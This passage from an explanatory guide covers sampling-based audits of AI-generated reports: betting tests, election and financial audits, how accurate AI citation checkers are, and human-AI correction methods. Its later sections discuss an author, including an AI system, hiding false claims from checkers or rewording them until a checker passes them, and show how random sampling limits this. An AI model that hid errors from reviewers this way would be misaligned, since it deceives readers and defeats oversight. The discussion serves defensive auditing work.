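The gambler can change the stake between checks, but only before seeing the next result. Hendriks adds that a gambler who switches to a new game has to continue with whatever money is left from the old one. A plan that allows no errors is the same as staking everything on each check, so the first error left the gambler with nothing. The reader who then drew a second batch of 59 broke Hendriks's rule by giving the gambler a new dollar.

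### What the freedom to continue costs

Staking everything gives the fastest result if there are no errors. Each right claim multiplies the wealth by 1/0.95, so it takes 59 checks to reach $20, the same number as in the fixed plan. The upper limit after any number of clean checks also matches the ordinary one, so a reader who planned 59 checks but stops after 30 clean ones can still report the usual limit of 9.5%. If the reader continues instead and finds an error on check 31, the limit stays at 9.5% however many more checks they make.

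Smaller stakes survive errors but take longer. It's also possible to split the dollar between two gamblers and add up their wealth. The table gives the number of checks needed to show that the error rate is below 5%, at 95% confidence:

| Errors found | Fixed plan for that number of errors | Staking 60% | Half the money staking 100%, half staking 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 97 | 68 |
| 1 | 93 | 127 | 150 |
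| 2 | 124 | 158 | 180 |

The fixed plans need fewer checks, but the reader must choose a row in advance. With either betting method, the reader can start without knowing which row will apply. Splitting the money requires only nine extra checks if the report is clean, so it suits a reader who expects no errors but doesn't want one mistake to end the audit.

Hendriks simulated 1,000 audits in which 2% of the items were entirely wrong and the tolerable rate was 5%. With stakes of 60%, the auditor needed 246 checks on average, with a standard deviation of 169. When errors were smaller but more common, with 10% of items each 20% wrong, the average fell to 167. The AICPA's fixed plan for the same case uses 162 checks. Under that plan, however, an account with the expected 2% error rate has only about an even chance of passing. If it doesn't pass, the auditor has to decide what to do next.

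### Election audits

The best-known use of sequential auditing is the risk-limiting audit of an election. Officials draw paper ballots at random and compare them with the reported result until they have strong enough evidence that the reported outcome is right. If they never do, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the maximum chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome.

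Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021), in *RiLACS*, show how to run these audits with confidence sequences. Suppose Alice reportedly beat Bob. Each ballot for Alice counts as 1, each for Bob as 0 and each invalid ballot as ½, so Alice really won if the average is above ½. The audit can end as soon as the lower limit on the average passes ½, but officials may keep sampling for reassurance without raising the risk. They can also switch to a full count at any point.

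The number of ballots auditors need to check depends mostly on how close the election was. In the simplest type of audit, which only looks at a sample of ballots, halving the margin roughly quadruples the sample (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026, *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*). In a comparison audit, where auditors can compare each ballot with the voting machine's own record of it, halving the margin only doubles the sample. In Connecticut, where people cast about 1.7 million ballots in 2024, a comparison audit needs around 1,200 ballots for a 1% margin and a 5% risk limit.

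These audits also need a reliable list to sample from. Fuller and colleagues warn that errors in the ballot count of each batch can invalidate the audit if they are about as large as the margin. In their model, making an accurate list takes 95% to 99% of the audit time in large states at moderate margins. Listing the claims in an AI report may likewise be a large part of the work of auditing it.

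An election audit tests a reported outcome, so it can stop long before it has a good estimate of the vote. A financial auditor may need to know how much money is misstated, which requires a narrow interval even if the accounts are clearly sound or clearly unsound. Someone deciding whether to rely on an AI report is usually closer to the election auditor's position. If a 5% error rate is tolerable, it makes little difference whether the true rate is 1% or 3%.

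### A sequential audit of financial accounts

Shekhar and colleagues adapted risk-limiting audits to financial accounts. Their aim is to estimate the share of the total recorded value that is misstated, to within a chosen width and at a chosen confidence, with as few checks as possible. They write this share as a weighted mean:

m* = Σ π(i) × f(i)

Here π(i) is transaction i's share of the total recorded value, and f(i) is the fraction of that transaction that is misstated, from 0 to 1. An auditor who insisted on certainty would check the largest transactions first and stop when the rest were too small to matter. Random selection lets the auditor stop much earlier, with a small risk of error.

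Suppose q is the probability with which the auditor selects the next transaction. The auditor checks it and calculates:

Z = f × π / q

Dividing by q compensates for transactions that had a higher chance of selection, so Z is right on average. The auditor then updates the wealth in the game against each candidate value m:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (Z − μ))

μ is what remains of m after subtracting the misstatement already found, and λ is the size of the bet. If m is the true share, the game is fair. If it isn't, a good betting strategy makes the wealth grow, and the auditor rules out m when the wealth reaches 1/α. The method sets each bet from earlier results, betting more when they have consistently differed from what m predicts and less when they have been erratic.

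The auditor also knows for certain that the total misstatement is at least the amount already found, and at most that amount plus the full value of every unchecked transaction. Combining these limits with the betting interval helps most when a few transactions hold most of the value.

When Shekhar and colleagues have no other information, they select transactions in proportion to value, as in monetary unit sampling, but never draw the same one twice. The ratio π / q is then the same for every remaining transaction, so Z depends only on how wrong the selected transaction is and how much value is still unchecked.

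They compared this with equal-chance selection in artificial ledgers, where the large transactions were on average 10 to 1,000 times the size of the small ones. In some ledgers the large transactions were 40% to 50% misstated and the small ones 0.1% to 1%, and in others these rates were reversed. They ran 500 trials of each setting, aiming for an interval 5 percentage points wide at 95% confidence. Selection by value gave narrower intervals in all four cases shown, particularly when there were few large transactions. With equal-chance selection and without the certain limits, the auditor had to check every transaction.

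### Predictions from an AI system

Shekhar and colleagues also wanted to use AI predictions of how wrong each transaction is without trusting them. One approach selects transactions in proportion to their value times their predicted error. If the predictions were perfect, every draw would give the same Z, and the auditor would learn the answer very quickly. But a transaction wrongly predicted to be sound would have almost no chance of selection. The approach therefore requires a guarantee that the predictions are accurate. In the simulation that tested it, every prediction was within 10% of the truth.

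The second approach uses the predictions as control variates, which remove predictable variation from a sample. The AI system can score every transaction, so the auditor knows the average prediction. Suppose it is 4%, and the first transaction drawn has a predicted misstatement of 30%. The auditor checks it and finds it is 30% misstated. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the accounts are badly misstated. But the prediction was 26 percentage points above average, so the auditor can subtract 26 points and record 4%.

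These adjustments average out to zero even if the predictions are poor, so they don't bias the result. The method uses earlier checks to set how much of each adjustment to apply. It applies most of the adjustment if the predictions have tracked the real errors and almost none if they haven't, in which case the audit continues as if there were no AI system.

To test this, the researchers made predictions by mixing the true errors with random noise in nine proportions, and ran 250 trials for each. The closer the predictions were to the truth, the fewer checks the auditor needed, and poor predictions made little difference. They also tried it on house sales in King County, Washington. They used the real sale prices as the recorded values but generated the misstatements themselves, mostly with a model that used details of each house. Predictions that had a correlation of 0.82 with these misstatements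 saved more checks than predictions with a correlation of 0.71.

All the errors in these tests were therefore simulated. In the main simulations, every transaction was at least slightly wrong, whereas most entries in a real ledger, or claims in a good AI report, are entirely right. The accounting firm PwC funded the research and its staff discussed it with the authors, but the paper doesn't include an audit of a real company.

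### Tests on real errors

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) tested similar methods on real mistakes. The main example is a set of 33,403 labels for animals photographed by camera traps in Kenya. Landowners can earn money from such records through biodiversity credits, so a wrong label can change a payment. The diversity score was 8.16 with the original labels and 4.94 after experts corrected them.

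Their method, ATLAS, divides the labels into groups and predicts the error rate in each from the checks so far. It sends more checks to groups that are large and hard to predict, but always leaves every unchecked label some chance of selection. Bad predictions make the audit slower without making its intervals invalid. The researchers compared it with the methods of Shekhar and colleagues on four datasets. These are the median numbers of checks needed to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points either way, at 95.5% confidence:

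| Method | Kenyan wildlife | CIFAR-10N (photos) | ReImageNet (photos) | CleanCoNLL (news text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, guided selection | 603 | 790 | 1,394 | 281 |
| ATLAS, random selection | 814 | 980 | 1,539 | 293 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, control variates | 2,016 | 2,404 | 2,631 | 233 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, selection by predicted error | Over 5,000 | Over 5,000 | 1,671 | 1,575 |

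A quarter of the audits behind the figure of 233 had not reached the target after 5,000 checks, so that figure makes the method look better than it was. Selection by predicted error did badly on the first two datasets, where the predictions were not guaranteed to be accurate. The second and third rows both use random selection, so the large difference between them must come from how each method predicts errors and turns the results into an interval. Choosing more cleverly which items to label saved another 26% in Kenya but only 4% on the news text.

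Lin and colleagues also tried a statistical model that needs fewer checks but makes stronger assumptions. It took a median of 250 checks to estimate the diversity score, compared with 1,625 for ATLAS. In 96 of 100 audits, its interval contained the true score when the audit stopped. But in 29 of the 100, at least one interval calculated during the audit did not contain it. Someone who stopped at one of those points, perhaps because time had run out, would have reported a wrong range.

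### Sequential checks on an AI report

None of these studies tested cited claims, but the betting calculation applies to any items that are selected at random and scored between 0 and 1, as long as each bet is placed before its result is known. A reader can shuffle the list of claims once in a spreadsheet, write down the staking rule, and then check the claims in order. Looking ahead for an easy source or skipping a hard one would invalidate the guarantee.

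With stakes of 60% on a 300-claim report, a reader who never checks the same claim twice needs 83 clean checks instead of 97 to show that fewer than 5% of the claims are wrong. That still takes about 14 hours. A reader with time for only 30 checks will usually do best to stake everything, though a wrong claim will then end any further progress.

The betting method also works when claims are weighted. In the earlier example of a report on a drug, the reader drew 25 claims in proportion to weight from a group with a total weight of 700. The tolerable misstatement was 84, or 12% of the weight. One claim was half wrong, and the report failed. Suppose the reader had instead drawn each claim independently and decided beforehand to bet everything against an error rate of 12%. Each right claim would multiply the wealth by 1 / 0.88, or 1.136, and the half-wrong one by 0.5 / 0.88, or 0.568. After 25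 checks the wealth would be $12.20, which isn't enough to accept the report. Four more right claims would take another 40 minutes to check and raise the wealth to $20.40, which is enough. An entirely wrong claim would have reduced the wealth to zero, leaving nothing to bet on later checks.

The stopping rule has to match the reader's question. An appendix by Shekhar and colleagues adapts their method to test whether misstatements are below a limit, but its rule allows early stopping only when the evidence shows that they are not. A reader who used it would have to check every item in a sound report. The election rule is better here because it lets the reader stop as soon as the upper limit on the error rate falls below the tolerable rate. The same appendix also suggests a way to account for errors corrected during the check. If at most 14 claims were wrong at the start and the reader has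 fixed two, at most 12 wrong claims remain.

Most reports have too few claims for a precise estimate of their error rate, since measuring one to within 2 percentage points took hundreds of checks even with the best method. Such estimates make more sense for someone monitoring an AI system across thousands of reports. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed for a steady stream of items like this. AI judges assess every item, and people check the ones where their answers are hardest to predict. On a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, it took about 870 human judgments to reach an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. The guarantee assumes that the items are independent draws from an unchanging source, so it would not hold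 if the developer updated the AI system halfway through.

It is less clear how much checking an AI system's predictions can save. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025), which combines predictions with betting in a more general way, reports that its method often cut the cost of collecting data by a factor of 100 to 1,000 in its case studies. But *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) cites a result that this kind of correction saves at most half of the human labels when the AI judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging. A reader who asks one chatbot to predict the errors of a similar one is probably in that position, and can expect to do at least half of the checks they would need without the predictions.

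## What if the checker makes mistakes?

The calculations so far assume that whoever checks a claim notices every error in it. Real checkers miss some errors and flag some correct claims. Checking more claims doesn't solve this, because a larger sample reduces only sampling risk. Suppose 10% of a report's claims are wrong, and the checker notices half of the errors it examines and flags no correct claims. As the sample grows, the share of claims flagged as wrong gets closer to 5%, not 10%. A reader who checks all 300 claims this way has no sampling risk but will find only about 15 of the 30 errors.

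### Correcting for missed errors

Let s be the share of errors that the checker catches when it examines them. If a share p of the claims is wrong, a random check finds an error with probability s × p. The chance that b checks all come out clean is then:

P(clean sample) = (1 − s × p)^b

This is the earlier formula with s × p in place of p. The ordinary upper limit is therefore a limit on s × p, and the reader divides it by s to get a limit on the true error rate:

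Corrected upper limit = upper limit / s

At 95% confidence, the correction has these effects:

| Share of errors the checker catches | Upper limit after 59 clean checks | Clean checks needed for a limit of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% | 59 |
| 90% | 5.5% | 66 |
| 80% | 6.2% | 74 |
| 60% | 8.3% | 99 |
| 50% | 9.9% | 119 |

Extra checks can make up for missed errors only if the reader knows s, the probability that the checker catches an error, and s can't be estimated from the sample itself. It also depends on the kind of error. If the checker only confirms that sources exist, s is close to zero for misattributed numbers, so even many clean checks provide almost no evidence that those errors are absent.

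One way to measure s is to plant errors and count how many the checker finds. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) did this in *To Err Is Human* for a GPT-5 system that looks for mistakes in formulas, figures and text. They put 90 errors into copies of their own papers, and the system caught 60%. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper in 2,500 published AI papers, and people confirmed 83% of the flags they reviewed. Multiplying 4.7 by 0.83 and dividing by 0.6 gives about 6.5 real mistakes per paper, more than the system flagged. The estimate is rough because the reviewed flags came only from papers with a potentially serious mistake, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

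A reader can run a small version of this test by having someone else alter 20 claims and mix them into the list. If the reader catches 16, the best estimate of s is 80%, but at 95% confidence it could be as low as 60%. If s is 60%, the limit after 59 clean checks is 8.3%. Each of the two limits has a 5% risk of being wrong, so the combined result has 90% confidence.

### Correcting for false alarms

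If the checker also flags a share a of the correct claims, the share of all claims it flags is:

Flagged rate = s × p + a × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the true error rate:

True rate = (flagged rate − a) / (s − a)

Choi and colleagues apply the same correction to accuracy rather than to error rates. It comes from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

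For example, suppose an AI checker catches 77.2% of wrong claims and flags 18.1% of correct ones, the average rates in *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), a test of an AI checker described below. If it flags 81 of a report's 300 claims, or 27%, the true error rate is (0.27 − 0.181) / (0.772 − 0.181), or 15%, which is 45 wrong claims. We would expect the checker to catch about 35 of them, so the other 46 flags would be false alarms.

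The correction becomes unreliable when errors are rare. If only three of the 300 claims are wrong, the checker will flag about 56 claims on average, and about 54 of them will be false alarms. By chance it might flag only 50, and the formula would then give an impossible error rate of −2.4%. An inaccurate value for a is an even bigger problem. If the checker flags 21% of the correct claims in this report instead of 18.1%, the estimate will average 5.9%, almost six times the true rate of 1%.

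Rechecking every flagged claim can remove most of the false alarms. The value of a is then close to zero, and the correction reduces to dividing by s. The missed errors remain, because nobody rechecks the claims that passed.

### How accurate are AI checkers at confirming that sources exist?

In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on 6,475 real references and 2,967 fake ones. They made 2,500 of the fakes by altering or inventing titles, authors and other details, and collected the other 467 from real manuscripts. Their own system searches the web and, if necessary, scholarly databases. It caught 97% of the fakes they made and wrongly flagged 4% of the real references in the same test set. In the set with the collected fakes, the figures were 95% and 5%.

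Other models did much better on one set than on the other. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the first set but 1,379 of the 2,889 (48%) in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 99% of the manufactured fakes but only 75% of the collected ones. Shi and colleagues argue that their manufactured fakes are realistic because GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 72% of both kinds. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's results show that not every checker catches both kinds equally well. It is therefore risky to use s and a measured on one set of references to correct results on another.

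*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) ran a similar test with 2,526 references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 16% of the real references. With a lookup tool, it caught 99% of the fakes, but its false alarm rate rose to 43%. Models with such tools tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although no database is complete. Rewording the instructions alone could change a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

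Kim and colleagues calculate that if 2% of references are fake, the best checkers flag six to ten references for every fake they find. Looking up every flagged reference is a heavy burden for a conference with thousands of papers, but not for a reader with one report. In a list of 100 references with two fakes, Sonnet would flag about 18, which would take about 20 minutes to look up.

### How accurate are they at support checks?

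Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder. LLM-AggreFact is a public benchmark of 11 datasets in which people have labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a given document. In November 2026 Hobbs and Hinson ran GauntletScore on all 29,320 test claims. Their system splits a claim into parts, asks AI models from different companies about them, and counts a contradiction only if two models agree. It scored 79.5% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims it catches and the share of supported claims it accepts. Guessing would score 50%, and the best published system scored almost the same as GauntletScore.

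Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, but they froze it before the test, ran each claim once and released every verdict. The benchmark supplies the right document, so the test doesn't measure whether the system can find it. Accuracy also varied widely by type of text. On news summaries, which tend to be right except for one detail, the system caught 58% of unsupported claims. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, it caught 59.5% and wrongly flagged 39.5% of supported claims. If a report resembled ExpertQA and 10% of its claims were wrong, the system would flag about 41.5% of all its claims. Correcting that figure with the average values of s and a would give an estimated error rate of 40%.

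A test on legal citations shows how much s depends on the type of error. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) introduces LePhantomCite, a benchmark built from 1,300 short legal texts. Most are excerpts from American appeal briefs filed before language models were common, half of them with planted errors. GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.4% of the errors in the test portion, but 59% of its flags were wrong.

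| Error | Type of check that finds it | Share caught by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Case that does not exist | Existence | 100% |
| Name of one case with the reference of another | Existence | 100% |
| Altered quotation | Support | 95.2% |
| Case that does not support the claim | Support | 83.2% |
| Wrong page | Support | 52.8% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result for wrong pages largely to free databases, which often lack the official page numbers. But better access may not be enough. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the claim. They caught at least 93% of the errors when Verma had replaced the citation with one to an unrelated case, but when only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models often accepted a page because it was on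 the right topic.

Verma also found a trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. On court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% of the wrong pages and wrongly flagged 4% of valid citations, while GPT-4o caught 61% and wrongly flagged 35%. Some of the planted errors may not have been errors, since legal analysts agreed with the intended labels only 84% to 88% of the time. Both legal studies date from the summer of 2026 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

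### Using a human sample to correct the AI

An AI checker can judge every claim in a report, and a person can check a random sample to find out how far its verdicts are off. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for this that makes no assumptions about the AI. Applied to an error rate, the estimate is:

Estimate = (1/n) Σ g(j) + (1/b) Σ [y(i) − g(i)]

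Here g is the AI's verdict on a claim and y is the person's, with 1 meaning the claim is wrong and 0 meaning it is right. The first term is the share of all n claims that the AI flagged as wrong. The second term corrects that share by the average difference between the two verdicts on the b claims the person checked.

Suppose the AI flags 81 of 300 claims, or 27%. A person checks 30 of the 300 at random and finds that five are wrong. The AI had flagged eight of the 30, including four of the wrong claims, and missed the fifth. Its rate in the sample is therefore 10 percentage points too high (8/30 compared with 5/30), and subtracting this from 27% gives a corrected estimate of 17% for the report. Unlike the false alarm formula, this method doesn't need benchmark values for s and a, because the person measures the AI's mistakes on the report itself.

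The correction removes the AI's bias but can add noise. With GauntletScore's average rates and 15% of claims wrong, 30 human checks combined with the AI's verdicts in this way are only as precise as about 22 human checks alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the AI's verdicts a weight, λ, in both parts of the formula. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the AI. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the AI is biased. The best weight in this example is about 0.38, which makes the 30 human checks as precise as about 39 without the AI. The control variates in Shekhar and colleagues' sequential audits use predictions in much the same way.

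This method suits large audits better than small ones because the usual confidence intervals rely on large samples. If the person and the AI agree on all 30 claims, every difference is zero and the correction appears to have no uncertainty. Stringer developed his bound for financial auditors partly to avoid this problem. A reader who can check only a few claims can still get exact confidence limits by drawing separate random samples from the claims the AI flagged and the claims it passed.

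### When does an AI checker save human work?

In October 2026, Choi and colleagues tested two ways to reduce human checking. They used 8,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro, which includes images.

The first method groups a model's answers by their stated confidence, then checks a random sample from each group and weights the results by group size. The stated confidence doesn't have to be accurate, because it only determines which group an answer belongs to. All eight models tested on MMMU-Pro were overconfident, one by almost 60 percentage points.

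How the auditor divides the checks among the groups does affect the error. For 200 checks of GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro, the typical error was about 2.5 percentage points when larger groups got more checks, which is the figure given earlier. It was 4.6 points when every group got the same number, because most answers were in the high-confidence groups and equal numbers left those groups with too few checks. A simple random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so even giving larger groups more checks saves only about a fifth of the checks.

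The second method has one model judge another's answers and corrects the result with the false alarm formula, using human labels to measure s and a. Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairs of models. On MMLU-Pro, only six pairs needed fewer human labels than a simple random sample, and on MMMU-Pro none did. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would take four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. The number of labels needed depends on how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy is a poor measure of this when most answers are correct, because even a judge that accepts everything will usually be right.

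Because the AI judge also costs money to run, it saves money only if each human label costs more than a break-even price. That price ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 across the six successful pairs. At $30 an hour, a ten-minute citation check costs $5, which is above the break-even price for five of the six. However, the calculation leaves out the cost of finding enough wrong answers to measure the judge's mistakes. An AI judge would also cost more if it had to read long sources instead of judging multiple-choice answers.

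These results apply to the false alarm formula, not to every way of using an AI checker. In the example with GauntletScore's average rates and 15% of claims wrong, the formula would need more than three times as many human checks as a simple random sample. Prediction-powered inference with the best weight would need about 23% fewer than the random sample. It does better than the formula because it estimates the error rate mainly from the person's verdicts and uses the AI's verdicts only to reduce noise.

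Both approaches assume the person is correct. Choi and colleagues point out that if the person also misses errors, the labels measure only how often the AI agrees with that person.

### Can AI models check each other without people?

Doing without human labels would be cheaper. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a limit on what is possible without them, but the theorem is about calibration error, not error rates. Calibration error is the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time when it states 90% confidence has a gap of 20 points.

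The proof compares two situations in which a model gets the same questions, gives the same answers and states the same confidence. Its confidence matches its accuracy in one situation and differs from it by d in the other. A method without access to the true answers receives the same data in both, so it has to give the same estimate of the gap, and that estimate is off by at least d/2 in one or both situations. A more capable AI judge or more questions would not lower this minimum error.

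Wang sets d as high as 1, which gives a worst-case error of at least one half. This extreme case describes a model that always states 0% confidence and is always right. Wang also gives a version for smaller gaps, in which the worst-case error is half the gap.

Wang then states that factual accuracy is a special case of calibration and that self-reported hallucination rates contain no information, but doesn't prove this separately. The underlying argument does apply to error rates if nothing is known about how the AI's verdicts relate to the truth. Suppose an AI checker passes all 300 claims in a report. It could give those same verdicts if all the claims were correct or if 30 were wrong in a way it never notices.

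The argument is weaker for a support check, because the checker can read the source. A passage that supports a claim in one situation also supports it in the other. The AI's verdict is therefore based on real evidence, but the reader doesn't know how reliably the AI interprets it. To find out, the reader needs some trusted labels or has to assume that the AI does as well on this report as on a benchmark. The differences between test sets in CiteAudit and GauntletScore make that a weak assumption.

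Signals that don't require labels, such as a model's stated confidence, can still help a reader decide what to check. In Wang's tests of three models on MMLU, an older set of questions, answers with higher stated confidence were more often correct.

### Errors that the writer and checker share

A reader needs to know how well a checker catches errors made by the system that wrote the report. If both models learned the same false fact or misread the same kind of table, s could be close to zero for those errors, even if it is high on a benchmark.

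A second checker adds less if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose each catches 80% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch 96%, and 59 clean checks give an upper limit of 5.2% on the error rate. If they miss exactly the same errors, together they still catch only 80%, and the limit stays at 6.2%.

There is some evidence that models share blind spots. Kim and colleagues found that the same two types of fake reference were the hardest for almost every model: real papers with the wrong authors, and titles that differ from a real one by a word or two. They didn't test whether a model is worse at catching its own errors. Choi and colleagues left self-checking out of their experiment, but cite earlier research in which AI judges favoured their own writing.

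Agreement between different models can still be useful. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, two models from different companies both classified 5,911 claims as supported, with high confidence. About 98.7% of these claims were in fact supported, compared with about 78% of all claims in the benchmark, so the agreement added a lot of information.

Checkers can also share mistakes because they use the same database. The LePhantomCite test included 132 correct citations that were missing from CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25%. So it makes sense to choose a checker from a different company than the writing model, give it a different database where possible, and have a person check a random sample of the claims it passes.

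### Accidental and deliberate errors

The values of s above come from accidental errors and from errors that researchers planted using fixed rules. Someone who wants a false claim to pass can choose the type of error that checkers miss most often. For GPT-5 on LePhantomCite, the average catch rate of 84.4% gives an upper limit of 5.9% after 59 clean checks. If every error were a wrong page number, the catch rate would be 52.8% and the limit would be 9.4%. A reader who suspects deliberate errors should use the catch rate for the hardest relevant type rather than the average.

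A checker may catch fewer errors than its benchmark score suggests. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 3,396 legal claims, some of which add a plausible detail that the court's decision never mentions, such as the length of the defendant's sentence or the name of the trial judge. A checker that looks only for contradictions would accept these claims. A writer who can use the same checker can also keep rewording a false claim until it passes. The checker will then miss that claim whatever its benchmark score, so the reader needs at least some checks that the writer could not try beforehand.

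## What can a sample guarantee when errors are placed to escape it?

A person or AI system that knows how readers check a text can put false claims where readers are least likely to look, with or without intending to deceive. A random sample can still put a limit on the text's error rate. But that limit doesn't cover how much harm each error does, whether the checker would recognise it, or anything missing from the list of claims.

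### Why hiding places don't help against a random sample

Two hypothetical reports each contain 300 claims, 30 of them wrong. The wrong claims are all at the end of the first report and scattered throughout the second. A reader draws 30 claims from each, using a method that makes every possible set of 30 equally likely.

Reordering the first report's claims can put its wrong claims in the same positions as the second report's. Each possible sample from one report then matches exactly one from the other, and a clean sample, meaning one that misses every error, always matches another clean sample. The two reports therefore have the same number of clean samples and the same 3.6% chance of producing one.

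The argument works for any two placements, so the exact formula, C(n − f, b) / C(n, b), depends on the number of wrong claims but not on their positions. An author gains nothing by using a computer to search for the best hiding places, because all places are equally good. The earlier 95% limit of 27 wrong claims after 30 clean checks therefore holds no matter who wrote the report, as long as the reader recognises an error when they see one.

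The author can still choose how many errors to risk. Thirty checks miss every wrong claim 53% of the time when there are six, 20% of the time when there are 15, and 5% of the time when there are 27.

A sample can miss every planted error even when each claim has the same chance of selection. If a reader checks every tenth claim in a list of 300, from a random starting point, each claim has a 10% chance of selection, but there are only ten possible samples. An author who expects this can falsify claims 7, 17, 27 and so on, and all 30 errors will escape nine times out of ten. Shuffling the list first prevents this because the author can't predict which claims will be sampled together.

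The reader must also make sure that nobody can predict the draw while the text can still change. Election audits are a good model. In *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California*, officials must report the votes in each batch of ballots before anyone selects batches to count by hand. The selection method can be public. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, assume that a cheater knows every precinct's chance of selection but can't predict the dice rolls. They suggest publishing the table of chances and a video of the rolls.

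### One decisive error

If one of 300 claims gives a false dose, a random check of 30 claims will miss it 90% of the time. Even a sample that covers most of the items can miss a single error. In February 2008, auditors in Marin County, California, checked a close vote on a school tax. Any one of 16 batches of ballots could have held enough error to change the result. The auditors counted 12 of the batches by hand, but if exactly one batch had held that much error, they would have had a 25% chance of missing it, according to *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California*.

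The remedy is to check every decisive claim. Checking the five in the earlier drug report takes 50 minutes, and the method works only if the reader can tell which claims are decisive.

An author can also concentrate the harm in a few items instead of one. Aslam and colleagues consider an Ohio congressional district with 640 precincts and an assumed winning margin of 1%. They assume that a cheat would change at most 20% of the votes in any precinct, because more would look suspicious. If all the precincts were the same size, the cheat would have to corrupt 16 of them, and a random sample of 93 would include at least one corrupted precinct 92% of the time. But the real precincts vary in size, and corrupting the seven largest is enough. A random sample of 93 would then include a corrupted precinct only 67% of the time.

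If every precinct has an equal chance of selection, restoring 92% confidence takes 193 precincts. Giving larger precincts a higher chance brings the average number back to about 93. In an earlier paper with the same title, *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, Rivest (2007) found that this method also helps when the budget is small, raising the chance of detection from 18% to at least 38% in a sample of 19 precincts.

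The 20% cap is a weak point in these calculations. The California paper finds no evidence for such caps and warns that they create a false sense of security. In Humboldt County, a voting system dropped all 197 ballots in a batch, and nobody noticed during the official count. Readers make a similar assumption when they expect any serious error in a report to look odd.

### True claims added as padding

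Bańka and Chudziak showed that adding true claims to a text makes its errors harder to find. The reader can shorten the list of claims instead of checking more of them.

Suppose only 60 of a report's 300 claims bear on the reader's decision, and five of those 60 are wrong. Thirty checks spread over all 300 claims miss all five errors 59% of the time. Sorting the claims by relevance first might take 50 minutes, as long as five checks, which would leave time for 25 checks. But if those 25 are drawn only from the 60 relevant claims, they miss all five errors 6% of the time.

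The conclusion then covers only those 60 claims. A claim that the reader wrongly sets aside as padding cannot be sampled, so this remedy is safest when irrelevant claims are easy to recognise.

### Many small errors

If readers check every decisive claim, an author can spread the harm over many minor ones. Aslam and colleagues designed a selection rule for this problem. The chance of checking an item is:

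p = 1 − e^(−h/w)

The reader decides at random, independently for each item, whether to check it. An item escapes with probability e^(−h/w), where h is the most harm it could do and w sets how strict the audit is. Two items both escape with probability e^(−h₁/w) × e^(−h₂/w) = e^(−(h₁ + h₂)/w), so the chance that several errors all escape depends only on the total harm they could do. One error with a harm of 10 is as likely to escape as ten errors with a harm of 1 each are to all escape.

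To have a 95% chance of catching at least one error in any set of errors with total harm M, the reader sets w to about M / 3. In the report on the drug, the tolerable total is 84, so w is 28. After checking the five key claims in full, the reader checks each supporting claim (weight 10) with 30% probability and each background claim (weight 1) with 3.5% probability. An author who falsified 84 background claims, or eight supporting claims and four background ones, would have a 5% chance of escaping detection in either case.

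This takes about 22 checks on average, compared with 25 in the earlier plan. But the number varies from draw to draw, and about nine of the checks are of background claims that hardly matter individually.

The rule can also do worse than a simpler check. Rivest gives an example with precincts of sizes 3, 4 and 5, where a cheat needs to corrupt precincts whose sizes total at least 8. With two checks on average, the rule detects the fraud 89% of the time. But the two smaller precincts total only 7, so the cheat has to corrupt the largest one, and always checking that precinct detects the fraud every time. Similarly, if errors in a report can change the decision only if one particular claim is false, the reader should check that claim first.

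### The part of the text checked least

Dividing a text into groups gives an author a place to hide errors. One earlier plan for the drug report checked all five key claims, 20 of the 45 supporting claims and five of the 250 background claims. If ten background claims contained errors, this plan would miss all ten 81% of the time, compared with 34% for a simple random sample of 30 claims from the whole report.

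A reader can accept this if background errors are harmless. Otherwise, one remedy is to assume the worst about whatever remains unchecked. The Marin County auditors did not sample the provisional ballots or a batch of six postal ballots, and assumed instead that these contained as much error as possible. That used up 195 votes of a 298-vote margin, so the outcome could be wrong only if errors in the other batches accounted for the remaining 103.

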